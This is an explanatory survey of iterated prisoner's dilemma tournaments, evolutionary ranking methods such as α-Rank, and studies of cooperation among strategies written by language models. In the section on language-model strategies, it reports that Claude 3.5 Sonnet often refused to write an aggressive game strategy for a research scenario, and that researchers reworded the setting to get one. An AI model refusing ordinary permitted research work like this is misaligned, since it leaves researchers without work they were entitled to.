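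Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times because some entries make random choices. TFT had the highest average score, 2.878 points per round, and won 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen averaged 2.861 and won 31%, so with different random numbers Axelrod could easily have announced a different winner. Forty of the 63 programs changed rank, mostly by one to three places. A program by Danny Champion dropped the furthest, from second to twelfth. Its code counted the opponent's cooperative moves but did not reset the count between matches. The researchers corrected this error but do not know whether it affected the published results.

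They then changed the field:

| Tournament | Result for TFT |
|---|---|
| Original entries | first on average |
| One added strategy | wins 85% of the possible tournaments |
| Two added | wins 72% |
| Three added | wins 61% |
| Four added | wins 75% |
| All strategies from a 2012 tournament by Stewart and Plotkin added | fourth |
| Original entries, with 1% of moves going wrong | below tenth |
| 272 strategies, including the whole library | below sixteenth |

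The rows for one to four added strategies cover every possible choice from the 209 newcomers in the library, nearly 79 million tournaments. Knight and colleagues describe the 85% as an increase over TFT's 63% in the original field, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the 63% reflects luck in single runs and the 85% seems to come from scores averaged over 250 repetitions. TFT wins the original tournament outright when scores are averaged this way, so adding one strategy stops TFT from winning in about 15% of cases. It is unclear why TFT's share of wins rises again when four strategies are added.

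TFT does well in the original field partly because the programs there cooperate 75% of the time on average. Many entrants had designed their programs with TFT in mind. Borufsen's program plays much like TFT but can escape from mutual defection and from the alternating defections that a mistake sets off. It came tenth of 272 strategies in the noisy tournament, the highest of any original entry. The noisy tournament is not an entirely fair test of the 1980 entries, since the entrants had no reason to prepare for mistakes.

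### What winning strategies have in common

Because a strategy's results depend on which other strategies enter, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) used thousands of different sets of entrants in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. In each of 11,400 trials, they drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random from the library and chose a match length of up to 200 rounds. They then ran four tournaments with the same entrants: a standard one, one with noise, one in which matches ended at random, and one with both noise and random endings. No strategy did well in all four types of tournament.

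In the standard tournaments, ten of the 15 best strategies were *trained*. A computer search had adjusted their parameters, such as the entries in a table of responses, to raise their average score against other strategies in the library. The study concludes that successful strategies tend to have five properties:

- They are nice, unless matches are short or mistakes are common.
- They retaliate readily in short matches and are more generous when there is noise.
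- They are slightly envious, meaning that they sometimes try to earn more than their opponent.
- They are clever, in the sense that complex rules can do well.
- They adapt to the field and cooperate about as often as the average entrant.

Axelrod advised against being envious or too clever. The new evidence for cleverness is weaker than it looks, because the winning strategies were trained against many of the opponents they later met. In noisy tournaments, strategies designed by people can still outscore the trained ones. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports 50,000 tournaments in which 5% of moves went wrong. DBS, which was designed by people to handle mistakes, scored 2.573 points per round, compared with 2.534 for the best trained strategy.

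The finding about average cooperation helps explain TFT's early success, since TFT copies its opponents and so cooperates about as often as they do. It is less useful as advice, because a program that cooperated at random at the average rate would still do badly. Winners probably end up near the average because they cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

### Good invaders and good resisters

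Entrants can also bring their own allies. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), a preprint of the same study, describes a 2004 anniversary tournament in which a team from the University of Southampton entered programs that worked together and took the top three places. In an evolving population, a strategy's allies are its own copies, which multiply as it spreads, so it matters how well it plays against them.

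In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) put 164 strategies from the library through a Moran process without mutation. They tested all 13,366 pairs in populations of 2 to 14 players. For each pair and population size, they ran the process 1,000 times from each of three starting points: one player using the first strategy, half the population using it, and all but one using it. A player's fitness was its total payoff from 200-round matches against everyone else.

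They also compared some simulation results with the exact formula for fixation probabilities. The results matched the formula for a pair of deterministic strategies but not for a pair that made random choices. The formula uses each pair's average payoff, while scores in the simulation vary from match to match.

These are the ranks of some of the strategies in populations of 14:

| Strategy | As invader | As resister |
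|---|---|---|
| Evolved FSM 16 (automaton trained for tournaments) | 1 | below 16 |
| Collective Strategy | 23 | 1 |
| TF1 (automaton trained for the Moran process) | 46 | 2 |
| TF2 (same) | 30 | 3 |
| TF3 (same) | 16 | 13 |
| ALLD | 101 | 102 |
| ZD-Extort-4 (an extortionate strategy) | 145 | 117 |

A single player using the best invading strategy took over the population in 21% of runs on average, compared with 7.1% for a neutral mutant. When everyone else used Collective Strategy, a lone outsider took over in only 0.16% of runs.

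The three best resisters all use a *handshake*, a fixed series of opening moves that lets a strategy recognize its own copies. Collective Strategy cooperates in the first round and defects in the second. If its opponent does the same, it cooperates until the opponent defects again. Otherwise it defects for the rest of the match. Over 200 rounds, two players using it earn 598 points each. Against TFT, it earns 206 points to TFT's 201. Both cooperate in the first round, only TFT cooperates in the second, and both defect in the remaining 198.

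By the formula, a lone TFT player among 13 users of Collective Strategy therefore has only about a 0.5% chance of taking over. A lone user of Collective Strategy among 13 TFT players has the same chance, since it earns 206 per match while they earn 600 from each other. A nice strategy would cooperate with the TFT players throughout and have the neutral chance of 7.1%. Handshaking strategies keep outsiders from invading by defecting against them, but the same defection makes it hard for them to invade a population of cooperators that retaliate. The best invaders are mostly nice strategies that retaliate. They resist invasion less well because other nice strategies are neutral against them and can drift in.

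TF1 and TF2 acquired their handshakes through an evolutionary algorithm, which changed the automata at random and kept the versions that most often took over a population when they started as half of it. The training used 150 opponents and lasted fewer than 50 generations. TF1 opens with two cooperative moves and a defection, and TF2 with one cooperative move and two defections. TF3, whose training included 1% noise, has no handshake. With one automaton per setting, it's impossible to tell whether noise was the reason, but noise would hurt Collective Strategy. If each player's moves go wrong 1% of the time, two players using it will on average make their first mistake after about 50 rounds, and they will then defect for most of the remaining 150.

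Rankings in the smallest population were a poor guide to rankings in larger ones. With two players, a strategy only has to outscore one opponent. ALLD ranked second at that size and ZD-Extort-4 sixteenth, but both fell quickly as the population grew because they earn little against their own copies.

These ranks also depend on the library, since each is an average that gives all 163 opponents equal weight. Because each population contained only two strategies, the simulations could not show one strategy making it easier for another to invade, as ALLC does for ALLD. The rare-mutation chain could link such takeovers and combine invading and resisting in one ranking. Doing this reliably for the best resisters would take more than 1,000 runs per pair, because many of their opponents take over too rarely to be observed in 1,000 runs.

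## Ranking trained policies by simulated imitation

A trained policy for playing Go or poker may contain millions of learned numbers, whereas tit-for-tat (TFT) can be described in one sentence. Computer scientists compare trained policies by playing them against each other, much as Axelrod did with tournament entries, and then have to turn the results into a ranking.

The usual way to rank policies is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. It gives each policy one number and predicts the result of a match from the difference between the two policies' numbers. These predictions fail when policies beat each other in a circle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. All three get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even chance in every match, when the true chances are 70% and 30%.

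A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of strategy for each player, possibly a random mixture, such that nobody gains by changing alone. It can exist even when strategies beat each other in a circle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each player picks each move a third of the time. But a game can have many equilibria. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two players who always defect (ALLD) are in equilibrium, and so are two TFT players. So are two players who both mix TFT with always cooperate (ALLC), as long as ALLC's share is at most 4/9. Finding even one equilibrium can also be very hard, except in special cases such as two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

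Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, proposed ranking policies by how long an imitating population would keep using them.

### From matches to a ranking

The method starts from an *empirical game*, or meta-game, a payoff table whose strategies are whole policies and whose entries are measured results, such as win rates. For seven versions of a Go program, the table has 49 entries, however complicated Go is. A *profile* lists one policy for each player.

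α-Rank then proceeds as follows:

1. Fill in the payoff table from recorded matches or from simulation.
2. Give each player's role its own population of m individuals. All members of a population start with the same policy, so the state of the model is a profile.
3. For each profile, consider every switch by a single population to another policy. If Δ is the payoff the switch would gain, a single mutant takes over its population with probability ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)), or 1/m if Δ = 0.
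4. Divide each ρ by the number of possible switches to get the probability of moving to that profile. The rest is the probability of staying put. Together these numbers form the transition matrix.
5. Solve for the stationary distribution, and rank the profiles by their shares of time.

Step 3 uses the formula for a constant advantage under the Fermi rule, with the selection intensity now called α, the *ranking intensity*. The advantage is constant because individuals play only against members of the other populations, and in the small-mutation limit those populations don't change while a mutant spreads. Steps 2 to 5 therefore give the long-run result of an imitation process without simulating it. Only the matches in step 1 may need a simulation.

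The method also has a one-population version for two-player games in which both players have the same options. The population's state is a single policy. Here Δ is what the mutant earns against the resident minus what the resident earns against the mutant.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Let a win pay 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, with one population of 50 and α = 0.1. A Paper mutant among Rock players earns 1 while they earn −1, so Δ = 2 and

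ρ = (1 − e^(−0.2)) / (1 − e^(−10)) ≈ 0.18.

This is nine times the neutral value of 0.02. A Scissors mutant among Rock players has Δ = −2 and takes over with probability 0.00001. The population therefore moves from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. It leaves each policy at the same rate, so it spends a third of the time at each.

If everyone played everyone, as in the simulations described earlier, users of the same policy would also draw with each other. The gap would then be about 1 instead of 2, and a winning mutant would take over with probability 0.10. The ranking would be the same here, but who plays whom matters a lot for tit-for-tat.

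Now suppose Rock beats Scissors by 1, Paper beats Rock by 0.5, and Scissors beats Paper by 0.1. The Nash equilibrium is to play Rock 1/16 of the time, Paper 5/8 and Scissors 5/16, as in a biased version of the game that Omidshafiei and colleagues analyze. In α-Rank, the time spent at each policy is inversely proportional to the probability that the policy that beats it takes over. At α = 1, this probability is 0.18 for Scissors taking over from Paper, 0.63 for Paper taking over from Rock, and 0.86 for Rock taking over from Scissors. The population therefore spends 67% of its time at Paper, 19% at Rock and 14% at Scissors. As α grows, all three probabilities approach 1 and the shares approach a third each.

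### Raising α until the ranking settles

The shares depend on α, whose value can't be determined from a table of win rates. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend starting with a small α and increasing it exponentially until the ranking stops changing. In the limit of large α, once the mutant appears, a switch that gains anything always succeeds, one that loses anything always fails, and one that makes no difference succeeds with probability 1/m. Beating an opponent 51% of the time therefore counts as much as beating it every time.

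This leaves a diagram called the *response graph*. It has a point for each profile and an arrow for each switch by a single player that leaves that player no worse off. By following the arrows, the populations eventually enter a *sink equilibrium*, a group of profiles that they can't leave but within which they can get from any profile to any other. Omidshafiei and colleagues call the random process within this group a *Markov–Conley chain*. A sink equilibrium with only one profile is a Nash equilibrium without random mixing. In rock-paper-scissors, all three policies together form the sink equilibrium.

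A game can have several sinks. At infinite α, the populations would stay in whichever sink they reached first, and there would be no unique ranking. So α has to be large but finite, which lets the populations occasionally cross from one sink to another. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. The populations spend half their time in each of the two ways of meeting, because the two sinks mirror each other. When one sink is harder to leave than the other, the populations spend nearly all their time there at high α, so the ranking can depend on crossings that are far too rare for any real population to experience.

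### Go, chess, soccer and poker

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to policies from several well-known projects, many of them from DeepMind, where most of the team worked.

| Game | What they ranked | Highest shares of time |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 7 versions of AlphaGo | full version, 1.00 |
| Chess | 56 snapshots of AlphaZero in training | 99.4% trained, 0.39; 93.9%, 0.22; 98.7%, 0.19 |
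| Simulated soccer, two a side | 10 trained agents | C, 0.42; A, 0.17; B, 0.16 |
| Kuhn poker, 3 players | 64 profiles | (2,3,3), 0.22; (3,3,3), 0.14 |
| Kuhn poker, 4 players | 256 profiles | (3,3,3,2), 0.08; (2,3,3,1), 0.07 |
| Leduc poker, 2 players | 9 profiles | (0,0), 1.00 |

The seven AlphaGo versions differ in which of three components they use, and the simulated population spends all its time on the version with all three. There are no cycles among the seven, so a simpler method would probably have picked the same winner.

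The method is more useful for chess and soccer. In chess, more training mostly gives a higher rank, but the snapshot taken 86.4% of the way through training ranks fifth, ahead of those from 88.8%, 90.3% and 93.3%. In soccer, many agents beat each other in cycles. Six of the ten keep a positive share, including three that were not singled out as the strongest in the study where they were trained.

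In Kuhn poker, a very small poker game, each player's policies are numbered by how many rounds of training they had. Policy 0 plays at random, and each later policy is an approximate best response to a mixture of the other players' earlier ones. The most-trained profile ranks second with three players and fifth with four, though with four the shares of time are so close that the order may mean little. In Leduc poker, a larger game, the simulation spends all its time at the earliest of three training stages. The game penalizes illegal moves, so one player's loss is not always the other's gain.

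These examples show that the method produces plausible rankings in games with up to four players. They are weaker evidence that the rankings are right, because there is no independent measure of which soccer agent is best. The shares measure time spent in a model, so the first chess snapshot's share of 0.39, nearly twice the second's, does not mean it is nearly twice as strong.

### Tit-for-tat under α-Rank

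The ten-round example is a useful test because the result of ordinary imitation is known. With 50 players and β = 0.1, the population spends 78% of its time at TFT.

In the version of α-Rank with two populations, write TFT/ALLC for the profile in which the first population uses TFT and the second ALLC. At α = 0.1, cooperation collapses in three steps:

1. **TFT/TFT to TFT/ALLC.** ALLC earns the same 30 points as TFT, so it takes over the second population by drift with probability 2%.
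2. **TFT/ALLC to ALLD/ALLC.** A defector in the first population now earns 50 instead of 30 and takes over with probability 86%.
3. **ALLD/ALLC to ALLD/ALLD.** The second population earns nothing from cooperating and 10 from defecting. Defection takes over with probability 63%.

At the third step, TFT can also take over the second population, which may lead back to cooperation. But once both populations defect, any switch by either one lowers its payoff, and mutual defection is the only sink. At α = 0.01, the process spends 40% of its time in mutual defection and 31% in mutual TFT. At α = 0.1, these shares are 96% and 3%, and the share for mutual defection approaches 100% as α increases further.

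The version with one population is even worse for TFT. It compares only what the two policies earn against each other, where TFT loses to ALLD 14 to 9, and leaves out the 30 points that TFT players earn from each other.

| Model, with populations of 50 and intensity 0.1 | Chance that a TFT mutant replaces ALLD | Long-run shares |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays everyone | 7.6% | TFT 78%, ALLD 20%, ALLC 2% |
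| α-Rank, two populations | 0.07% | both ALLD 96%, both TFT 3% |
| α-Rank, one population | about 10⁻¹¹ | ALLD almost 100% |

In an ordinary well-mixed simulation, TFT players also play each other, which puts them ahead once there are five of them. In the two-population version, members of the same population don't play each other, so TFT players face only defectors and stay one point behind however many of them there are. TFT must then spread through the whole population by luck, which is about a hundred times less likely.

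The high-α limit also disfavors TFT. At β = 2, even in the ordinary model, the population spends about 85% of its time at ALLD, because strong selection removes a lone TFT player before TFT can spread to five players.

α-Rank's result is correct for the process it models, but that process poorly describes a single community whose members play and copy each other. A model with two populations makes more sense when the roles are separate, as with buyers and sellers who copy only others in the same role. For cooperative policies within one community, it would be better to calculate fixation probabilities from the full payoff table, including what users of the same policy earn from each other.

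The result also depends on ALLC, although populations hardly ever use it. If TFT and ALLD are the only policies, mutual TFT and mutual defection are both sinks. The first mutant to leave mutual defection loses 1 point, while the first to leave mutual TFT loses 16. The ratio of time at mutual TFT to time at mutual defection is then e^(15(m − 1)α), or about e^73 with the settings above. Adding ALLC therefore shifts nearly all of the populations' time from mutual TFT to mutual defection.

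### Adding copies of a policy

Developers often test many near-identical versions of a program, so it matters whether copies can change a ranking. Omidshafiei and colleagues point out that adding copies of a weak policy raises the Elo rating of a policy that beats it.

α-Rank has a related problem. Take the one-population version of rock-paper-scissors with equal wins, and enter Scissors twice. When everyone plays Paper, two of the three possible mutants can now take over instead of one, so Paper lasts half as long as before. Rock gets 40% of the time, Paper 20% and each copy of Scissors 20%. Rock moves from a three-way tie to first place, although no result between the original policies has changed. Someone who wanted Rock to win could submit extra copies of Scissors.

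Copies of a policy outside every sink don't distort the ranking, because the simulation spends no time on that policy at high α. When policies form cycles, it is sensible to merge near-duplicates before ranking, or at least to check whether removing them changes the order.

### When the payoffs are estimates

The win rates in an empirical game come from a limited number of matches, and at high α a small error can reverse an arrow in the response graph. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, worked out how many matches are enough. Suppose payoffs lie between −M and M, there are K players and |S| profiles, and every switch changes the switching player's payoff by at least Δ. All the arrows are then correct with probability at least 1 − δ if each profile is played more than

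8M² ln(2|S|K/δ) / Δ²

times. For two players with ten policies each, payoffs between −1 and 1, and 90% confidence, this comes to about 6,600 matches per profile when the smallest gap is 0.1. When it is 0.01, the number is about 660,000. This guarantee is for the worst case. In their simulations with moderate values of α, about 1,000 matches per profile gave reasonably accurate rankings for the soccer and poker data.

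Nobody knows the smallest gap in advance, so Rowland and colleagues also designed a procedure that doesn't need it. It keeps a confidence interval for each payoff, plays more matches for comparisons in which the intervals overlap, and stops when none do. Demanding too much certainty can be a mistake. The soccer data involve 900 comparisons, and with a limit of 100,000 matches, the strictest settings used most of the matches on a few close comparisons and left many other arrows wrong. Looser settings spread the matches more widely and made fewer errors in total.

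*Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (2021) chooses the matches that are most likely to change the final ranking, which avoids wasting matches on two policies that are both far from the top.

No amount of noisy sampling can establish that two payoffs are exactly equal. The procedure by Rowland and colleagues may never stop in this case, and they exclude it from their guarantees. In the ten-round example, the path from TFT to defection begins with a tie. The three strategies there make no random choices, so one match shows the tie exactly. If the same payoffs were estimated from noisy data, a random error could change the top of the ranking. Mutual TFT would become a sink if TFT appeared to earn slightly more than ALLC against TFT. If it appeared to earn slightly less, ALLC would replace TFT quickly instead of by drift.

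A range for each share is therefore better than a single number. Rowland and colleagues show how to calculate the lowest and highest share a profile could have, given the confidence intervals for the payoffs. At high α these ranges can be wide even when the payoffs are known quite well.

### Many players

With K players and k policies each, there are k^K profiles. Omidshafiei and colleagues describe α-Rank as tractable because its running time is polynomial in the number of profiles. Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2020), in *α^α-Rank*, object that this number grows exponentially with the number of players. They compare the claim to listing every possible route in the travelling salesman problem and then calling the search fast relative to the length of the list.

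Their objection is right for games with many players, but their cost estimate seems wrong. They estimate that building the transition matrix for 20 players with eight policies each would cost about a trillion dollars, but their own formula for the number of operations, with the processor speed and hourly price they use, gives roughly $72,000. The real obstacle is memory, since the matrix would have about 1.6 × 10²⁰ nonzero entries, or more than a billion terabytes at eight bytes each. Someone would also have to play matches for 10¹⁸ profiles. With two players none of this is a problem, since even 100 policies each give only 10,000 profiles.

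Yang and colleagues offer a method that doesn't store the whole matrix. It starts with a guess at the stationary distribution, then repeatedly picks a random profile and adjusts the guess to reduce the error in that profile's equation. On random matrices with 10,000 rows, it was about a thousand times faster than a standard implementation of α-Rank. They add a shortcut that gives each player only a few policies at first, finds the top profile, adds each player's best response to it, and repeats. In a driving simulation with five cars and 3,125 profiles, the shortcut found the profile they knew to be best, in which every car drives sensibly. They also report success on a physics problem with about 33 million profiles. The worst case is still exponential, and the shortcut can miss the top profile if it starts from a bad selection of policies, so they run it from several starting points.

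Symmetry helps more when players are interchangeable. *From Competition to Centralization* (Wu, Thiery and colleagues, 2024) models auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, where companies bid for the right to assemble the next block of transactions. Ten bidders with three bidding styles have 59,049 profiles, but only 66 if only the number of bidders using each style matters. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated auctions for each of the 66. When all bidders had equal connection speeds and similar access to private transactions, α-Rank gave the entire share to the profile in which everyone bids aggressively. If everyone bid cautiously, each would still win a tenth of the auctions and keep more of the money, but any one of them could win more by bidding higher. This is essentially a ten-player prisoner's dilemma. When five bidders had much better access to private transactions, those five bid less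 aggressively and still won most of the auctions.

### Do sinks match the replicator equation?

α-Rank allows only one population to change at a time. In the replicator equation, all the populations can change at once. Omidshafiei and colleagues justified their method partly by a link between the two: every *attractor* of the replicator equation contains at least one sink equilibrium. (An attractor is a smallest set of states that draws in all nearby paths.) If each attractor contained exactly one, the response graph would be a complete guide to the long-run outcomes of the equation.

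Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, prove that this is not always so. One of their counterexamples contains a small game with three players, who choose 0 or 1. Everyone earns 1 if an odd number of players choose 1, and nothing otherwise. From the profile 000, any single player gains by switching to 1, and then nobody wants to switch again. The arrows therefore never lead from 000 to 111. But suppose all three populations start with the same small share w choosing 1. The replicator equation becomes

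dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

This is never negative, so w rises from near 0 towards 1/2, and from just above 1/2 it rises to 1. The three populations can therefore move together from 000 to 111 with only a tiny push at the halfway point. In the full counterexample, 000 and 111 belong to different sinks, but any attractor that contains 000 must also contain 111. α-Rank would treat the two outcomes as separate even though the replicator equation connects them. Biggar and Papadimitriou also found more complicated counterexamples with two players.

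They also prove that sinks and attractors do match in two-player games that meet a condition called *pseudoconvexity*. The condition applies to every group of four profiles formed by two policies for each player. If exactly three of the four are in the sink, the two players' gains from switching away from the profile diagonally opposite the missing one, within the group, must add up to zero or less. A computer can check all these groups quickly.

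Two-player zero-sum games always meet the condition, and so do tables of win rates once a constant is subtracted. The match therefore holds for much of what people use α-Rank for, as long as each player has a separate population. It is less certain for games with three or more players, where α-Rank was supposed to have the greatest advantage over older methods.

Even a perfect match shows only where paths end up, with little about how long they take or which starting points lead there. In the ten-round example, mutual defection is the only sink. But if nearly everyone in both populations starts by playing TFT, the replicator equation keeps them cooperating forever, because it has no random drift to raise ALLC's share past the point where defectors can invade.

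### Policies for games that unfold over time

In a *dynamic game*, actions change the situation that players face next, as in driving or most video games. An empirical game reduces a dynamic game to a table by recording only the average total that each policy earns over a whole game. Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, apply this procedure to a game in which two players colour the blocks of a map and try to avoid giving neighbouring blocks the same colour. They trained 11 policies with different styles, such as a preference for warm colours or for easy blocks, and ran 5,000 games for each pair of policies.

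At high α, the entire share went to one profile, in which one player prefers warm colours and easy blocks and the other prefers cool colours and hard blocks. This is intuitive because such players rarely get in each other's way. But there is an error somewhere in the analysis. Koliou and Vouros write that the game's only two pure Nash equilibria are other profiles, and take this as evidence that α-Rank finds something different from an equilibrium. Yet their response graph shows no arrows out of the top profile, which makes it a Nash equilibrium by definition.

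At α = 2, the mirror image of the top profile, with the two players' styles swapped, is not among the top six. The two players seem to be interchangeable, so the two profiles should have equal shares. The quoted average payoffs range only from 3.13 to 3.21, and sampling error may have reversed some of the arrows. Confidence intervals for the shares would have shown whether the data could support any ranking.

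Reducing a dynamic game to a table also hides why a policy does well. Two policies with the same average may fail in different situations, and α-Rank treats them as identical.

### Other ways to rank policies

*Nash averaging* uses an equilibrium instead of an imitation process. For a two-player zero-sum game, it picks the equilibrium that spreads its weight most evenly, which is unique, and rates each policy by its average payoff against that mixture. Copies of a policy don't distort the ratings. If Scissors enters twice, for example, the two copies split its one-third weight. Nash averaging is therefore the better choice for a two-player win-or-lose game if people might submit duplicates. On the chess snapshots, Omidshafiei and colleagues found that both methods favored the most recent ones but ranked some snapshots differently.

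Outside zero-sum games, the rating depends on which equilibrium one picks. In the ten-round example, against an opponent who always defects, ALLD earns 10, TFT 9 and ALLC 0. Against a TFT opponent, TFT and ALLC earn 30 and ALLD only 14. Both opponents play an equilibrium strategy, but the two rankings are nearly opposite.

Ratings can instead use a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared random signal recommends a policy to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. Standard optimization methods can find one efficiently from the payoff table, even with many players and payoffs that aren't zero-sum. There are usually many of these equilibria too, but choosing the most evenly spread one gives a unique answer. The table still grows exponentially with the number of players, so the problem Yang and colleagues raised remains.

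Another proposal, which Koliou and Vouros mention, borrows voting rules from *social choice theory*, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Each opponent can act as a voter that ranks the policies by how much they earn against it. In the ten-round example, ALLC and ALLD both rank ALLD first, while TFT ranks it last, so ALLD beats TFT by two votes to one. Voting uses only the order of the payoffs, so one match with an enormous score can't dominate the result. But voting is as sensitive to the list of entrants as Axelrod's tournaments were. If two more copies of TFT enter as voters, TFT beats ALLD by three votes to two.

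## Simulated populations of language-model strategies

A *large language model* is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. A researcher can describe the game to the model, ask it for a strategy and run that strategy, much as Axelrod ran the tournament entries people sent him. Since 2024, several groups have put such strategies into simulated populations to see whether AI systems acting for different users would drift toward cooperation or exploitation.

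### Strategies written on request

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one model at a time:

1. The researchers ask the model to describe a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in words. The prompt names an *attitude*: aggressive, cooperative or neutral. They collect 25 strategies for each attitude.
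2. ChatGPT-4o turns every description into a Python program, whichever model wrote it. The researchers check the programs for safety and fix or replace faulty ones.
3. Each of 12 players has an attitude. Every pair plays 1,000 rounds at the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, on the Axelrod library. For each match, a player draws one of the 25 programs for its attitude at random.
4. A Moran process, with total payoff as fitness, replaces one player's attitude with a copy of another's.
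5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until all 12 players have the same attitude.

They ran this 100 times per condition, starting with either four players of each attitude or eight aggressive players and two of each of the other attitudes. In a noisy version, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. They also tried three prompts. The *direct* prompt explains the game, and the *self-critique* prompt adds a step in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer. The *scenario* prompt describes a situation such as a trade negotiation without using the language of game theory.

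Willis and colleagues asked language models to write whole strategies as programs because earlier work had found that models choosing one move at a time miss simple patterns, such as an opponent who mirrors them. A program can include code that detects such patterns, and people can inspect and test it before use. Players draw a new program for each match because the study is about the typical behaviour a prompt produces rather than which of the 25 programs is best. The Moran process represents a system in which newcomers favour approaches that have done well.

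The cooperative and neutral programs were much alike. Most open with cooperation and then play roughly like tit-for-tat, while the aggressive ones usually open with defection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about sharing scientific findings, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

If attitude made no difference to payoffs, each attitude would win in proportion to its starting share. Aggression would then win 33% of runs from the equal start and 67% from the start with eight aggressive players. With the direct prompt, aggression won 14% and 66% of runs from the same two starts for ChatGPT-4o, and 4% and 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

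The exact formula for fixation probabilities explains ChatGPT-4o's figures quite well. Aggressive players earned 1.81 per round against each other and about 2.2 against the rest. Cooperative and neutral players earned 1.55 against aggressive ones and about 3 among themselves. If cooperative and neutral players are treated as one type, the formula gives aggression a 21% chance of taking over from the equal start and 61% from the other start, both within two standard errors of the observed figures. With eight aggressive players, both types earn almost the same, about 1.94 per round, so the 66% mostly reflects aggression's starting share.

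If attitudes mutated rarely and with equal probability, the same payoffs would lead the population to spend about 18% of its time at aggression, whatever the starting mix. The one-population version of α-Rank would instead rank aggression first, because it compares attitudes only in direct matches, where aggressive players outscore cooperative ones 2.09 to 1.55.

### Newer models and the effect of noise

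Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. The table below shows some of the results alongside those from 2025. Each cell gives the percentages of runs won by the aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes, in that order.

| Model and prompt | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Eight aggressive | Eight aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
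| ChatGPT-4o, direct | 14/53/33 | 16/42/42 | 66/19/17 | 59/20/21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 4/49/47 | 15/37/48 | 36/24/40 | 41/20/39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 2/49/49 | 24/40/36 | 12/47/41 | 60/23/17 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, direct | 2/53/45 | 14/47/39 | 22/38/40 | 52/25/23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct | 2/49/48 | 20/39/41 | 24/38/38 | 61/23/16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | 14/42/45 | 31/35/34 | 36/32/32 | 63/20/17 |
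| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scenario | 24/47/30 | 40/28/32 | 65/19/16 | 77/9/14 |
| Starting shares | 33/33/33 | 33/33/33 | 67/17/17 | 67/17/17 |

(One ChatGPT-4o entry adds up to 102%, so the original table contains a small error.)

From the equal start without noise, the aggressive attitude won between 2% and 27% of runs, always below its starting share. The cooperative attitude came first in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, a result Zúñiga Bolívar stresses, but in five of the 12 it was within two points of the neutral attitude. Cooperative and neutral programs behave so similarly that chance often decides which of them wins. The aggressive attitude's win rate is therefore more informative than which attitude came first.

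Self-critique raised the average payoff of aggressive strategies relative to cooperative ones in all four newer models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ratio rose from 0.61 to 0.91. In noiseless runs that started with eight aggressive players, this model's aggressive strategies won 12% of the time with the direct prompt and 59% with self-critique.

Noise brought the results closer to the starting shares by shrinking the differences in earnings. With self-critique strategies from ChatGPT-4o and eight aggressive players, the other four earned about 13% more than the aggressive ones without noise but only 6% more with it. Aggression's wins rose from 49% to 63%, close to the 67% expected from chance alone. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise disguises aggression, since a defection may be an accident, but aggressive players in their noisy matches earned no more than the others against any kind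 of opponent, so selection still worked against them.

For some later models, noise gave aggression a real advantage. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026) ran the same test on four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. With Qwen3-Max, the direct prompt and an equal start, aggression won 1% of runs without noise and 44% with noise. The next table compares aggression's wins with its starting share, counting the 12 combinations of model and prompt in each study. With 500 runs, a gap of more than five percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

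| Condition | Study | More than 5 points below | Within 5 points | More than 5 points above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start | May | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| | August | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal start, noise | May | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| | August | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Eight aggressive | May | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| | August | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Eight aggressive, noise | May | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| | August | 3 | 3 | 6 |

In the last condition, aggression won more than half of the runs in every case, but it started with two thirds of the players. It clearly gained from selection in only eight of the 24 combinations. (The text of the May study says that two of its 12 combinations exceeded 67%. Its table shows three, although the third, at 70%, could easily be chance.)

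*Not a Monolith* mainly concludes that Chinese models differ from one another. With the direct prompt, an equal start and no noise, aggression won 9% of runs for DeepSeek, 8% for GLM, 2% for Kimi and 1% for Qwen. The average is 5%, the same as for the four models in the May study.

In the May study, each company's model translated its own strategies into code, so a difference between models could come from their coding rather than their strategies. The August study used GPT-5.4 Mini to translate all the strategies. The paper presents this as a change from the original method, but Willis and colleagues had also used a single translator.

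As a check, Zúñiga Bolívar had a second model retranslate eight of the 75 strategies for each model and prompt. Aggression's wins changed by at most four points, but the number of combinations led by the cooperative attitude rose from six to nine. This confirms that counting cooperative wins is unreliable. The check is weaker evidence that the aggressive results don't depend on the translator, because nearly 90% of the programs stayed the same.

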